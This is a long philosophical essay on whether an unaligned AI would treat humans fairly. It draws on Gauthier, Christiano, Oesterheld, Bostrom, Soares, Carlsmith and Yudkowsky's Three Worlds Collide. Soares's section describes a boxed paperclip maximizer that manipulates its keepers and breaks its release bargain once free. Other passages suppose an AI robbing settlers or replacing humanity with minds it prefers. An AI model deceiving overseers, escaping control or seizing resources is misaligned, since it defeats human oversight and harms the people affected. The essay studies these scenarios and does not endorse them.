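Contractarians think self-interested people have good reason to accept moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to Thomas Hobbes and gives two grounds for it: other people can hurt us, and everyone can gain from cooperation. David Gauthier developed a well-known modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers work out what each could get alone and then divide what cooperation adds. If they can divide it freely, each gets an equal share. They also keep the agreement even when cheating would benefit them, because others can often tell who is disposed to cheat and will avoid them.

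Suppose a paperclip maximizer can produce 40 tonnes of goods a year alone, a human settlement can produce 10, and together they can produce 90. They split the extra 40 tonnes equally and end up with 60 and 30. This triples the settlers' income, even though the AI doesn't care about them. Later the AI builds robots that do everything the settlers did for it, and it can produce 80 tonnes alone. The two sides still produce 90 together, but they would now produce the same amount apart, so they have nothing to bargain over.

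The settlers could then lose even their own 10 tonnes. Gauthier forbids bargainers to improve their starting position by robbing the other side first, on the grounds that people won't willingly keep a bargain with someone who robbed them. An AI that doesn't want a bargain lacks this reason not to rob the settlers.

Gauthier's theory of agreement leaves out animals and infants mainly because they have little to offer. The philosopher Eggers calls it a misunderstanding to blame their inability to consent, because the agreement Gauthier has in mind is purely hypothetical. An eloquent adult whom the AI doesn't need is therefore no better placed than an infant. Parents who have something to offer could insist that the AI protect their children, but the children's safety would then depend on their parents' love.

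### Christiano's good successors

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano asks how happy people should be if an AI they had failed to align used the universe's resources for its own ends. He mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He guesses that flourishing unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, but says more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

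Some people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are picturing children who spread through space making strange machine art. He finds an automated PepsiCo maximizing some machine version of profit just as realistic. Such an AI might deserve compassion if it were conscious, but that wouldn't make its goals good. It might also be better than humans at seeming human, which could make anyone who doubted its goals look like a monster.

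Christiano does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his argument starts from the golden rule. He wants to relieve the suffering of people in extreme poverty and animals on factory farms, though they have little to offer him, largely because he would want the same from them if their situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. He argues that if AI is hard to align, people who refuse to build any unaligned AI are using the power they have because they got here first, and may be running a serious risk of extinction to do so. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien mind. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, but he expects real AIs to differ from us in ways that make the comparison confusing.

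### Exchanging worlds

Christiano then describes a plan that he calls completely insane. People simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization. Shortly before the simulated people reach our stage of maturity, the simulators show them the real world and give them control of it. Because the simulated people live in computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and have less to fear from ecological disaster. If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and get a new one inside an alien simulation. Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

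A selfish civilization could keep its own planet and also accept one from a more generous civilization, so the simulators should test the civilizations they create and release only those that would likewise hand control to others. One reader of the essay pointed out that a civilization willing to hand control to anyone is no better a choice than a random one, so the simulators need to find one that would also test its own candidates.

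Suppose 10% of civilizations are nice in this sense, and a test passes 95% of the nice ones and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 simulated civilizations, 100 are nice, and 95 of those pass. Of the other 900, 90 pass. So 185 civilizations pass, and only about 51% of them are nice.

To compare this with Christiano's gamble, assume for simplicity that a nice successor is worth as much as an aligned AI and that any other successor is worth nothing, like extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, while a civilization that has passed the test is worth only about 0.51. Let f be the share of the other civilizations that the test wrongly passes. The test matches the gamble when 95/(95 + 900f) = 0.9, so f must be about 0.012. That means the test can wrongly pass only about 11 of the 900 other civilizations, but it currently passes 90.

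Both assumptions matter a good deal. If a nice successor were worth only 85% as much as an aligned AI, even a perfect test would not be good enough. The original test would be good enough if half of all civilizations were nice, since 475 of the 525 that passed would be nice. Nobody knows how common niceness is among evolved species, so we can't say how strict the test would have to be.

Another reader doubted that people could predict an alien society well enough to run such a test, and thought this might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The simulators can't just watch the aliens, who would be running large simulations of their own that would take too much computing power to copy. Christiano replied that the simulators could show the aliens invented results and see how they reacted. He also admitted that the argument depends on whether a civilization can look nice during the test and then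 betray its hosts.

A civilization could join this exchange without caring about anyone else. Its members can't tell whether they are running a simulation or being tested inside one. If they are being tested, agreeing to release their own simulated aliens may get them out. Christiano thinks this should appeal even to people who consider only what their actions cause. But a selfish and prudent species could then pass the test honestly. We would learn how that species treats simulated strangers, but much less about what it would do with the stars afterwards. So it is probably generous to assume that a nice successor is as good as an aligned AI.

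Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time over decisions they can't reverse. He regards a good successor as a plausible plan B.

### Cooperation without contact

Christiano's civilizations eventually meet, but Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents can also cooperate with others they will never meet, by taking those others' values into account. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on the topic up to 2025, although the center says the topic is not one of its current research priorities.

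Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, each of whom cares only about their own money, receive the same letter and can't talk to one another. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D, but a player always gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. The letter also says that all twenty think alike about such puzzles. A player who chooses C therefore has good evidence that the others are choosing C too, and Oesterheld thinks this makes C the better choice. When Hofstadter tried his version on 20 friends, 14 of them defected, the equivalent of answering D.

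If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. A paperclip maximizer might create a little art or happiness when doing so took few resources. Its choice would be evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere, who care about art or happiness, make paperclips when doing so takes few of theirs.

In the simplest case, with two agents, cooperation pays when

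b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

Here c is what the helper gives up and b is what the other agent gains. P(C|C) is the chance that the other agent cooperates if the helper does, and P(C|D) is the chance that it cooperates if the helper defects. If the two make the same choice 80% of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so b has to be more than 5/3 of c. If they match only 51% of the time, b has to be more than 50 times c. Oesterheld expects the vast number of distant agents to make up for the weak correlation with each one.

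This reasoning can protect the weak in a way that Gauthier's can't, because the agents who receive help need not be the ones who return it. In one of Oesterheld's examples, the leader of an advanced civilization finds a primitive one that still suffers from curable diseases. Advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. But most civilizations conceal themselves, and nobody knows which is the strongest. Sparing the weaker civilization is evidence that stronger ones will spare the leader's own.

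A civilization that knew it was the strongest would lose this reason to treat others fairly. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can give $5 to those further down or keep $2. If nobody knows their place in the line, they all have reason to give. If they do know, the person at the front can't gain from anyone else's generosity and keeps the $2. The second person expects this and does the same, and so on down the line. An updateless agent would still give, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its position. A superintelligence that took over everything within reach might conclude that it was at the front, at least locally. Whether it went on giving could then depend on whether it was updateless.

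To get help, the weak also have to reason in the right way. An agent gains nothing by helping those who don't cooperate on these grounds, because fellow cooperators all know that they won't be excluded themselves. That leaves out young children, nonhuman animals and, according to Oesterheld, most philosophers. Oesterheld cares about all of them for their own sake, and says that this kind of cooperation is strongly at odds with ordinary morality about who matters. A cooperator who loved children could still get help for them, as a parent could in Gauthier's bargain.

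Evidential cooperation can also require an agent to help beings it thinks have no feelings. One of Oesterheld's characters, Luca, cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that nothing in a computable universe has any. Luca still has reason to further the goals of the people who live in such universes, because similar reasoners may then further his. In another example, twenty sadists play the donation game, and the payoff is time to torture a slave. They should cooperate because each of them then gets more time. Evidential cooperation requires them to respect one another's goals but does not protect the slaves.

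### The cosmic host

Powerful beings might enforce fair treatment more directly. Bostrom (2024) introduced the term "cosmic host" in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They could be ancient civilizations, superintelligences, a god, or the people running a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, and that its members may have developed norms, as countries have.

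The host could influence places it doesn't control. Its members could model how a distant AI treats weaker minds, then use that to decide whether to make some of what the AI wants in regions they do control. An AI that understood this would have a reason to follow their norms whatever its own goals were. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out those norms. He wants people to build one that would be a good cosmic citizen, respecting the norms without pushing too hard for its own way.

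Those norms may well not favour the weak. Bostrom mentions several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per person, one per civilization and one per joule of free energy. If votes were allocated by energy, an AI that had covered a star in solar panels would have many times as many votes as humanity.

Bostrom separates prudential reasons to respect the norms from moral ones. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train may have a moral reason to leave the window open because the others want it open, even if the passenger is strong enough to ignore them and shut it. Superintelligences would presumably recognize both kinds of reason. Bostrom expects them to act on the prudential reasons, but says that acting on the moral ones may require intrinsic moral motivation. Some prudential reasons also depend on an AI's uncertainty about its situation, and could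 disappear as it learned more.

### Soares on who pays for it

Soares thinks hopes of this kind often come from a misunderstanding. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he discusses a paperclip maximizer that takes into account how other agents' choices can depend on its own reasoning. It cooperates with a similar agent only because it expects to get more paperclips that way, not out of the friendliness people tend to imagine. If its opponent were a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the maximizer would ordinarily defect, since the rock can't respond to anything it does.

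Soares thinks people who release an AI they don't understand are in much the same position as the rock. Suppose someone has a paperclip maximizer in a box and will let it out in return for half the universe. They study its code, put the chance that it will keep its word at 50%, and decide that an average of a quarter of the universe is better than what they would get from the next AI. But a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them, so they would have released it too. Once the maximizer is free, it can work out that its honesty had no effect on its release, break the agreement, and make twice as many paperclips.

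An AI would benefit from honesty only if people could tell an honest AI from a treacherous one. Soares suspects that anyone who understood minds that well could build an aligned AI instead. He also expects that a real AI would manipulate its keepers long before the bargaining got this far.

Asking for less might not help much. If people wanted only one star, the AI would need to be extremely sure that they hadn't really foreseen its actions in order to refuse. Soares estimates that this would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, or odds of roughly one in 38 sextillion, and thinks a superintelligence could plausibly be that sure after studying the people involved.

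He has similar doubts about help from elsewhere. Friendly beings in other universes would have to give the maximizer paperclips in exchange, and they could probably do more good with the same resources in a universe where it wasn't in charge. If simulators reward some kinds of behaviour, they might as easily reward an AI for filling space with corkscrews as for being nice to humans. People might also promise that, if they survive, they will run many copies of the AI and give it 1% of the universe for having been kind. But an AI that gave people half the universe would then end up with 51%, when it could have kept all of it. He allows that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from the AI and give them somewhere to live, but that would depend on the aliens' compassion.

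The objection is very persuasive against a direct bargain between humans and an AI they can't understand. It is weaker against evidential cooperation, where nobody has to inspect the AI or decide whether to release it. Such cooperation depends on how closely the AI's choices match those of distant agents who could make paperclips, and on how many of those agents want creatures like us to survive. No one has a reliable estimate of either. Soares also points out that distant beings could want many other things from a paperclip maximizer, such as giant gold obelisks, and human survival would have to compete with all of those requests.

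### Values and policy

A reader asked Christiano whether his appeal to the golden rule concerned an agent's values (what it wants) or its policy (how it acts after working out the best way to get what it wants). The reader worried that someone who valued aliens directly, and whose decision theory also recommended being nice to them, might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Christiano answered that the intuition comes before any division between values and decision theory, and that the division seems very murky to him. If either one turned out to explain the intuition, he would treat the intuition as weaker evidence about the other, though he might still endorse some double counting.

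People may well be unable to sort their own intuitions this way, but the distinction matters in judging whether an AI is cosmopolitan. Cosmopolitan concern doesn't depend on getting anything back, so it has to be part of what the agent wants. To check for it, imagine that the other party loses all its power, and then that nobody anywhere will ever reward the agent for helping:

| Why the agent treats others fairly | If the other party has no power | If no return can come from anyone |
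|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's bargain | Stops | Stops |
| Exchange of worlds, joined out of prudence | Can continue | Stops |
| Evidential cooperation | Continues for those who reason alike | Stops |
| Cosmic norms, followed out of prudence | Continues if the norms protect the weak | Stops |
| The golden rule, held as a value | Continues | Continues |

The last column can be hard to interpret for an updateless agent. Such an agent might keep helping after it learned that no reward would ever come, because it was following a policy that it had expected to benefit from before it knew its place in the line. An observer might mistake it for a cosmopolitan. To tell the difference, we would have to ask whether it would still have helped if it had never expected to benefit from helping in any position. Oesterheld draws a similar distinction between caring about others and helping them for some further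 reason, and compares the second kind of helper to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to stay out of trouble.

A bargaining AI might also make other minds' welfare one of its final goals so that partners would trust it. Its concern for them would then survive both changes in the table. But most partners would ask only that the AI keep its agreements with them, and few would offer it more to care about creatures who will never have anything to trade. The AI would have reason to care about those creatures mainly if some of its partners were already cosmopolitans.

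## Thought experiments about aliens that care in other ways

An AI could care about other minds for their own sake, but in a way that people would hate. Human kindness has many details that could have come out differently. Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* lists some of them, including patience, sensitivity to cheating, the weight given to others' aims, how a mind guards against those who exploit its kindness or pretend to be kind, and what separates "live and let live" tolerance from real warmth.

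An alien could have only part of what humans call kindness. One alien might adopt nearly all of a neighbour's aims but have patience for only one change of plan. It would work for months to help her build a house, then burn the house down when she asked to move a second window. Another might never lose patience and forgive every injury, but adopt almost none of anyone's aims. People could cross its land safely for centuries, but it would do nothing to save them from drowning in a flood.

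Soares thinks people overlook such possibilities because they have only met human minds. Someone who had seen horses but never an engine might likewise expect every powerful vehicle to taste good when cooked.

How rare suitable minds are depends on how much variation people could accept in each setting, as well as on the number of settings. If there were five independent settings and people could accept 90% of the positions on each, about 59% of such minds (0.9^5) would suit them. If people could accept only half the positions on each, about 3% would. With twenty settings, the figure would be about 12% even if people could accept 90% of the positions on each. The settings would also stop being independent if the alien changed them when people complained, and much of the argument between Christiano and Soares is about whether it would.

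### A species that eats its children

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes two alien species whose morals horrify humans. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human research ship arrives at the remains of a nova and finds an alien ship already there. Neither side opens fire. The aliens send a vast archive and a short message, which the humans' computer translates as "you have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies". The message is a kind of compliment, because the aliens' word for "good" literally means eating children.

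The ship's psychologist works out how this could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and began to farm crystals for food when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each tribe kept its young in a shared pen and could not feed them all. A parent gained by putting more young in the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if the adults ate most of the young. Tribes came to treat parents who hid or favoured their own children as traitors, and the Babyeaters' sense of honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the same feelings.

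The Babyeaters' children are old enough to talk, and they protest as the adults eat them. Perhaps one in a hundred survives. Their parents love them, and the Babyeaters admire parents for overcoming that love. The practice began as a way to avoid starvation. Once they had the technology, the Babyeaters could have changed their bodies to have fewer children, but they chose to keep the practice, which by then had become a final goal.

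The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. Their wars ended only after they adopted the scientific method and learned from it that a large group can make a reasonable mistake when it has too little evidence. The Babyeaters who accepted science killed all those who didn't, and since then they have lived in peace and executed only individual heretics. The psychologist warns the crew not to persuade them that eating children is wrong, because they would then exterminate themselves.

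The aliens' science fiction suggests what they would want for other species. Nearly all the other species in it eat their children, and in some stories wise elders explain that no species could learn to cooperate otherwise. In a few stories, explorers meet monsters who let their children live, and the explorers must wipe them out.

### A species that can't bear pain

The second species, the Superhappies, is far more advanced than the other two. They seem to store genes and thoughts in the same chemical form, and they share what they think and feel through sex. They have removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble from their lives. They also feel other beings' emotions as their own, so when they learn what happens to Babyeater children, all but three of their ship's crew are too upset to work. Human suffering hurts them as well, and they ask humanity to get rid of it. They will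 answer any child who calls for pain to stop, even if it takes 65,536 ships.

Akon, who leads the human crew, points out that the Superhappies must value some pain, since they let themselves suffer with others. Their spokeswoman says they never saw a need to exclude pain from their sympathy. If they met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop sharing its pain and give themselves an urge to reduce it instead. Akon says that humans chose to live with pain. The spokeswoman answers that choice matters less to the Superhappies than to humans, and that human children haven't made this choice.

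The Superhappies' plan for a species beyond repair is evidence that they don't help others just to relieve their own discomfort. They would still want to reduce the species' pain after they had stopped feeling it, whereas an agent that wanted only to feel better would drop the sympathy and leave.

The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious. The young could still run, scream and utter simple objections, but they wouldn't suffer. In return, the humans and the Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them just before they became conscious. Humans and Babyeaters would give up pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. The Superhappies would learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour and come to want more complicated pleasures, so long as their total pleasure didn't fall much.

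The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and intend to change them by force. Akon notices that the offer is still more generous than anything his own crew had planned, since the humans hadn't thought of compensating the Babyeaters. He also suspects that the Superhappies would have made the same offer if they had been the weaker side. He is inclined to accept. In one of the story's two endings, the crew member who watches over everyone's sanity knocks him out and takes command.

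One reader suggested that the Superhappies could turn human pain off by default and let people turn it back on. That would protect children who hadn't agreed to suffer, and adults could keep their pain. The Superhappies' point about children therefore doesn't justify everything they demand. Another reader wondered what would become of the Superhappies if they kept making bargains like this and every new species pulled their values in the same direction.

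### Whom they care about, and how

The four dimensions of concern make the differences between these species easier to see. Soares mentions *Three Worlds Collide* and another Yudkowsky story, "Kindness to Kin", as illustrations of how much the details of kindness can vary. The second title suggests another case, a mind that is kind only to its relatives.

| | Scope | Weight | Standard of benefit | Independence from return |
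|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Their own kind and, to judge by their fiction, aliens who eat their young | Very high: parents give up children they love | The good of the tribe, whatever the child says | Mixed: they punish anyone who holds back, but kept the practice when they no longer needed it |
| Superhappies | Any species they meet that can suffer | Very high: they will change their own values | Pleasure and freedom from pain, with little weight on choice | High: they offer payment to species that can't demand it |
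| Humans in the story | Their own kind and the Babyeaters, especially the children | High, though some would refuse to stop being human | An end to the children's suffering, with some respect for the adults' culture | High: the children have nothing to offer |
| A mind kind only to kin | Relatives, the closest first | High for close relatives, zero for strangers | Possibly each relative's own wishes | High: it would help a helpless nephew |

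The Babyeaters are capable of great sacrifice, but their concern for aliens seems to depend on how those aliens behave. Their ship never fires on the humans, who don't eat their own children, but its crew may at first have assumed that humans did. In some Babyeater stories, a species that spares its young has to be wiped out. If those stories reflect Babyeater morals, the Babyeaters lack cosmopolitan concern.

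The mind that is kind only to kin could match most humans on every dimension of caring except scope. It might study what its relatives want, serve them patiently and ask for nothing back. A better understanding of other minds wouldn't make it care about strangers, because it never cared about its relatives for being minds.

Of the aliens in the table, only the Superhappies come close to cosmopolitan concern. They care about creatures that distress them and can't reciprocate, and they give those creatures a great deal. They are frightening because of what they count as a benefit, and the amount they are willing to give makes this worse. A species with the same standard that devoted a billionth as much to others might only have given humanity some painkillers.

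Readers also found gaps in the Superhappies' concern. One asked why nobody in the story mentions cats, chimpanzees and dolphins, which suffer too. Another thought the Superhappies could avoid the pain that unhappy children cause them by not looking for any. Both complaints are fair, and human benevolence has the same gaps.

### What invented species can show

If the Superhappies story is coherent, it shows that a mind could have deep and unselfish concern for others and still fail to treat people well by people's own standards. It doesn't matter that the Superhappies don't exist, because a possible case is enough to refute the claim that such concern must lead to good treatment.

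It is harder for fiction to show that something could evolve. In the discussion of the novella, Yudkowsky said he would consider it cheating to describe anything evolution couldn't produce. But he needed aliens that ate babies, so he settled on them first and found an explanation afterwards. One reader objected that parents could more simply have evolved to feed only some of their own young, without such an elaborate system of cooperation and punishment. Another doubted the Superhappies' biology, because molecules that can store a whole genome move too slowly to carry thoughts. If these readers are right, evolution may never produce either species. A designed mind could still have the Superhappies' values, since an engineer doesn't have to follow an evolutionary path.

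A story can't show how common such minds are, because writers pick whatever aliens suit their argument or plot. A gentler version of Yudkowsky's aliens would have been just as easy to invent, as with Soares's Ant Queen. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky chose a species whose children suffer horribly, rather than one that merely spends its resources on paperclips. That choice makes the humans' wish to intervene much easier to share. Estimating how common kindness is requires other evidence, such as the evolutionary arguments.

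### Whether a slightly kind helper would listen

In the comments on Soares's essay about cosmopolitan values, Christiano and Soares argued in 2023 about whether a real AI with a little pseudokindness would behave more like the Superhappies or like a considerate neighbour. Christiano gave the example of people who care about cows. He said they care a little about the actual cows getting what they want, and try not to do anything the cows would find perverse if they understood it. He contrasted this with merely liking how cows look and wanting a world full of better cow-shaped objects.

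Soares agreed that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would do it that way, because there are so many ways to satisfy a preference. An AI could go by what people say they want, by what their choices reveal, or by what they would want after long reflection (their extrapolated volition). For example, a man might say he wants to quit smoking but buy a packet every day, and if he thought about it for years, he would realize that he most wants to make up with his daughter. An AI that went by his words would take away his cigarettes, one that went by his choices would bring him more, and one that went by his extrapolated volition might help him write to her.

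All of these AIs would satisfy a weak agent's preferences in some sense, but Soares thought most versions would go badly. If an AI simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people could use them without harming themselves. A baby has preferences but presumably none about growing up, so the AI would have to decide whether to let it age.

He also doubted that humans would be pseudokind to aliens. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it alone, because human kindness comes mixed with a desire to influence how others turn out. An AI would have a different idea of how others should turn out. It could also care somewhat about people and still devote no resources to them as they are, if it could use those resources for something similar that it liked better.

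Christiano thought this misdescribed how ordinary people help. Most people who tried to help some creatures would notice if the creatures hated it, and would try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might "help" in a way the recipients considered as bad as murder, but thought this was unusual. Respect for others' preferences often includes respect for their autonomy, so a helper doesn't need a correct theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing them.

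Christiano imagined a weak species waiting for humans to arrive. One member thinks the humans gain nothing by murder and seem to care slightly about being nice, so perhaps they will let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how its society should look, and will transform it in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano found the hopeful view more sensible. The creatures can communicate clearly and have preferences about as coherent as human ones, as would most adults facing an AI.

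Soares answered that he expected people to approve of each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, which worried him more than help they openly disliked. Suppose that people accept any change that keeps 95% of what they value at the time. After fifty such changes, only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of their original values would remain. A helper that insisted on keeping at least half of the original values would refuse the fourteenth change. But the same rule would probably also block the changes in values that a five-year-old goes through in becoming an adult.

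Soares also worried about beings that get power before wisdom. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one permanently if they could. He suspected that well-meaning humans would struggle to avoid this if they could magically grant an alien species its wishes.

### Leaving them alone

Another participant asked why such a helper would have to do anything. A helper afraid of ruining an alien's life could leave it alone and give it neither power nor wisdom. The helper could also care about how the alien wants to change its own mind, since that is a preference too. On this view, doing right by someone is doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me".

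A human who knew nothing about how an alien ought to think could still notice that the alien wanted to consult its elders before deciding, and could wait for it to do so. This is a good reply to the charge that a helper must impose its own idea of reflection. But some aliens, like some people, will have no settled views about how they want to change, and their elders may disagree.

Another participant took strict non-intervention as a first approximation of pseudokindness. The helper would seal off the weak beings together with their surroundings, give them some computing power and let them run. This avoids manipulation, but people in a sealed world could still destroy themselves, for example by building a dangerous AI. To prevent this, the helper would need some account of which outside influences are acceptable.

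Leaving people alone also requires some sacrifice from anyone who wants their planet. One participant roughly estimated that sparing the Earth might delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought that was about right for keeping it habitable. An AI would need very little kindness to accept this delay unless it was in a great hurry. Someone else added that people's wish not to die out is so simple and deep that almost any way of reading their preferences should detect it. People themselves often protect endangered species while doing hardly anything for the individual animals.

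But a tiny amount of kindness might come with other tiny desires. An AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to people's wishes might give another trillionth to enjoying power over them, or to watching its enemies suffer. The participant who raised this possibility thought a quick death might be better than the combined result of those desires. Christiano replied that he had only been disputing the idea that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. His own estimate of the danger allowed for an AI that cared about people in ways that conflicted with their survival.

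Soares's arguments are stronger against the hope that people would flourish than against the hope that they would survive. A helper that notices when people tell it to stop, and does so, will avoid the worst outcomes even if it is wrong about nearly everything else. Helping people live well over thousands of years, as their values change, is far harder, and Christiano didn't claim that a trace of kindness would be enough for that.

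### Habryka on existing minds

Pseudokindness is concern for whatever weak beings happen to exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, thought an AI might start out with something like it at a roughly human level of ability, but he didn't expect the concern to survive much reflection.

A mind that cares about others may eventually ask why those who exist now should have priority over all those who could exist. Habryka thought he would probably stop giving them priority if he reflected long enough. An AI with human-like sympathies might decide that its kindness was really directed at an ideal that living people match poorly. He suggested, as pure speculation, that a language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than any person at producing internet text. Such an AI could replace humanity with these minds and consider that the kinder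 choice.

Christiano first took Habryka to mean that people who thought for longer would want to destroy existing beings and replace them with something better. He doubted this because few people other than utilitarians are impartial between those who exist and those who don't. Habryka said his point was more general. He expected concepts like "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preference" to turn out to be confused. He didn't know what it means for a rat to want something, and he thought an AI might have the same trouble with people. He thought humans could also end up disagreeing with one another about kindness after enough reflection.

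One participant replied that most humans and aliens would, on reflection, still want to preserve existing beings who wished to live, and that many would make binding promises before they had finished reflecting. Another wrote that nice people don't try to be as nice as possible, so there is little reason to expect a nice AI to pursue whichever plan it considers nicest.

Habryka's worry applies most clearly to an AI that treats kindness as a quantity to maximize. A woman who loves her brother wouldn't replace him with a more lovable man, or think it more consistent to do so. If an AI cared about particular people in this way, finding better candidates for its concern would give it no reason to abandon them. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce, if any.

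### Niceness as a response to what others want

Carlsmith's account of niceness explains why a kind agent might not go looking for replacements. In an interview he discusses, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. In the scenario, Fridman could escape and take over their world. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't slaughter all the aliens while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed.

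Carlsmith infers that niceness can't just be a preference for the best arrangement of matter, because living creatures are almost never the best one. A utilitarian with enough power might take everyone apart to make hedonium, matter that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. A nice agent gives some direct weight to other agents' preferences. The aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason for it not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. The Superhappies respond mainly to what others feel, so on this account they are compassionate without being especially nice.

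The extreme version of this idea is preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences. Carlsmith thinks it fails because of possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists. An agent that wanted only to satisfy preferences might create billions of new minds that craved gravel, then give it to them. It would also have to help make paperclips if enough agents wanted them, and side with a crowd of sadists against one victim.

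Carlsmith combines responsiveness to preferences with respect for boundaries. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who fill their garages and warehouses with paperclips. Someone who cares about joy and beauty may think this is a waste, but a liberal wouldn't seize the warehouses. If Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip makers whose society contained no suffering, Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave them alone. The Babyeaters are different because they kill children who don't want to die. Carlsmith would still consider it a catastrophic waste if the law-abiding group turned nearly all the reachable universe into paperclips, but he denies that this would be the same kind of wrong as murder.

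Carlsmith admits these ideas are not neutral. People have to decide what belongs to whom, when a parent or a state loses the right to privacy, and whether rich paperclip makers should pay taxes to help poor staple makers. He doesn't expect every kind of mind to reach the same answers.

### Asking those who receive the help

Christiano's helper and Carlsmith's nice agent both take account of what the recipients want. This suggests testing alien kindness by asking whether its recipients would consent to it. An AI could apply the test without sharing any human taste, and humans could apply it to aliens. The test gives sensible answers in many cases: Babyeater children object to the winnowing, and some of the human crew would rather die than let the Superhappies change their species.

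The test works best as a veto, meaning that the helper holds back whenever the recipients refuse. Its mistakes will then mostly deprive them of help, whereas a helper that does whatever they ask may kill them by mistake.

The helper still has to decide whom to ask. Akon tells the Superhappies that he can't speak for all humankind, and their spokeswoman replies that his decision is a good indication of what other human leaders would decide. She may be right, but predicting that people would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. One reader compared relying on Akon's answer to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia. Carlsmith also raises the possibility of aliens who think humans don't count because human minds lack some feature the aliens consider essential. Such aliens might ask one another for consent and never think of asking us. The consent test therefore can't settle who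 counts, because the helper has to decide that before asking anyone.

Infants can't say what they want. They cry when they are hungry but also when a doctor vaccinates them, so a helper that always obeyed their cries would leave them unprotected against disease. Infants left alone would die. One reader of the novella argued that human babies would accept an invitation to live with the Superhappies and that it would be right to let them go. Another replied that children take too long to become capable of consent. A helper could instead consider what the child would approve of as an adult, but the child might grow up grateful for its upbringing whether Superhappies or humans raised it.

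Nobody can ask minds that don't exist yet for their consent, and their creator can decide in advance what they will say. The Superhappies plan to breed young Babyeaters that scream and object but aren't conscious, so their objections wouldn't mean that anyone was refusing. One reader proposed the reverse, conscious children who want their parents to eat them. These children would consent, but most people would still think that whoever decided to create them with that wish had wronged them, because they had no say in that decision.

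Sadists may happily consent to being helped with their plans. Requiring the consent of everyone affected would protect their victims, but it would also let a paperclip maximizer veto every park and hospital, since it would prefer paperclips there. The Babyeater adults could veto the rescue of their children. Avoiding this requires saying that a child's wish to live gives it a veto and a parent's wish to eat it doesn't. Most humans would readily agree, but the Babyeaters wouldn't, and requiring consent doesn't settle that disagreement.

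An AI that can shape people's wishes can get them to consent to almost anything. After the Superhappies changed humanity, the changed humans would probably be glad of it, so their approval would be little evidence in favour of the change. Asking people beforehand would help, as would letting them compare each proposal with what they wanted at the start. But any AI that talks to people will change some of their wishes, as teachers and friends do. It would need a way to tell persuasion from tampering, and it couldn't rely only on the judgement of people it had already changed.

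## Whether an alien value could be what people mean by cosmopolitan

Suppose people knew everything an alien had done, what it would do in any other situation, and what it wanted each time. They could still disagree about whether it was cosmopolitan in its own way, because they could disagree about what standard the word "cosmopolitan" applies and whether the alien's own standard is relevant. Philosophers have had much the same argument about "good" and "right", often by imagining strangers who use those words for different things.

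### A standard that doesn't depend on the speaker

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of using the word "sexy". In the first, whether someone is sexy depends on who is looking. In the second, the word stands for one particular taste, so the answer depends only on the person being looked at. Yudkowsky thinks "right" works in the second way. It stands for a long list of questions, such as whether the child lived, whether anyone else died, and whether people are happy and control their own lives. The list doesn't change with the speaker, though nobody could write it all out.

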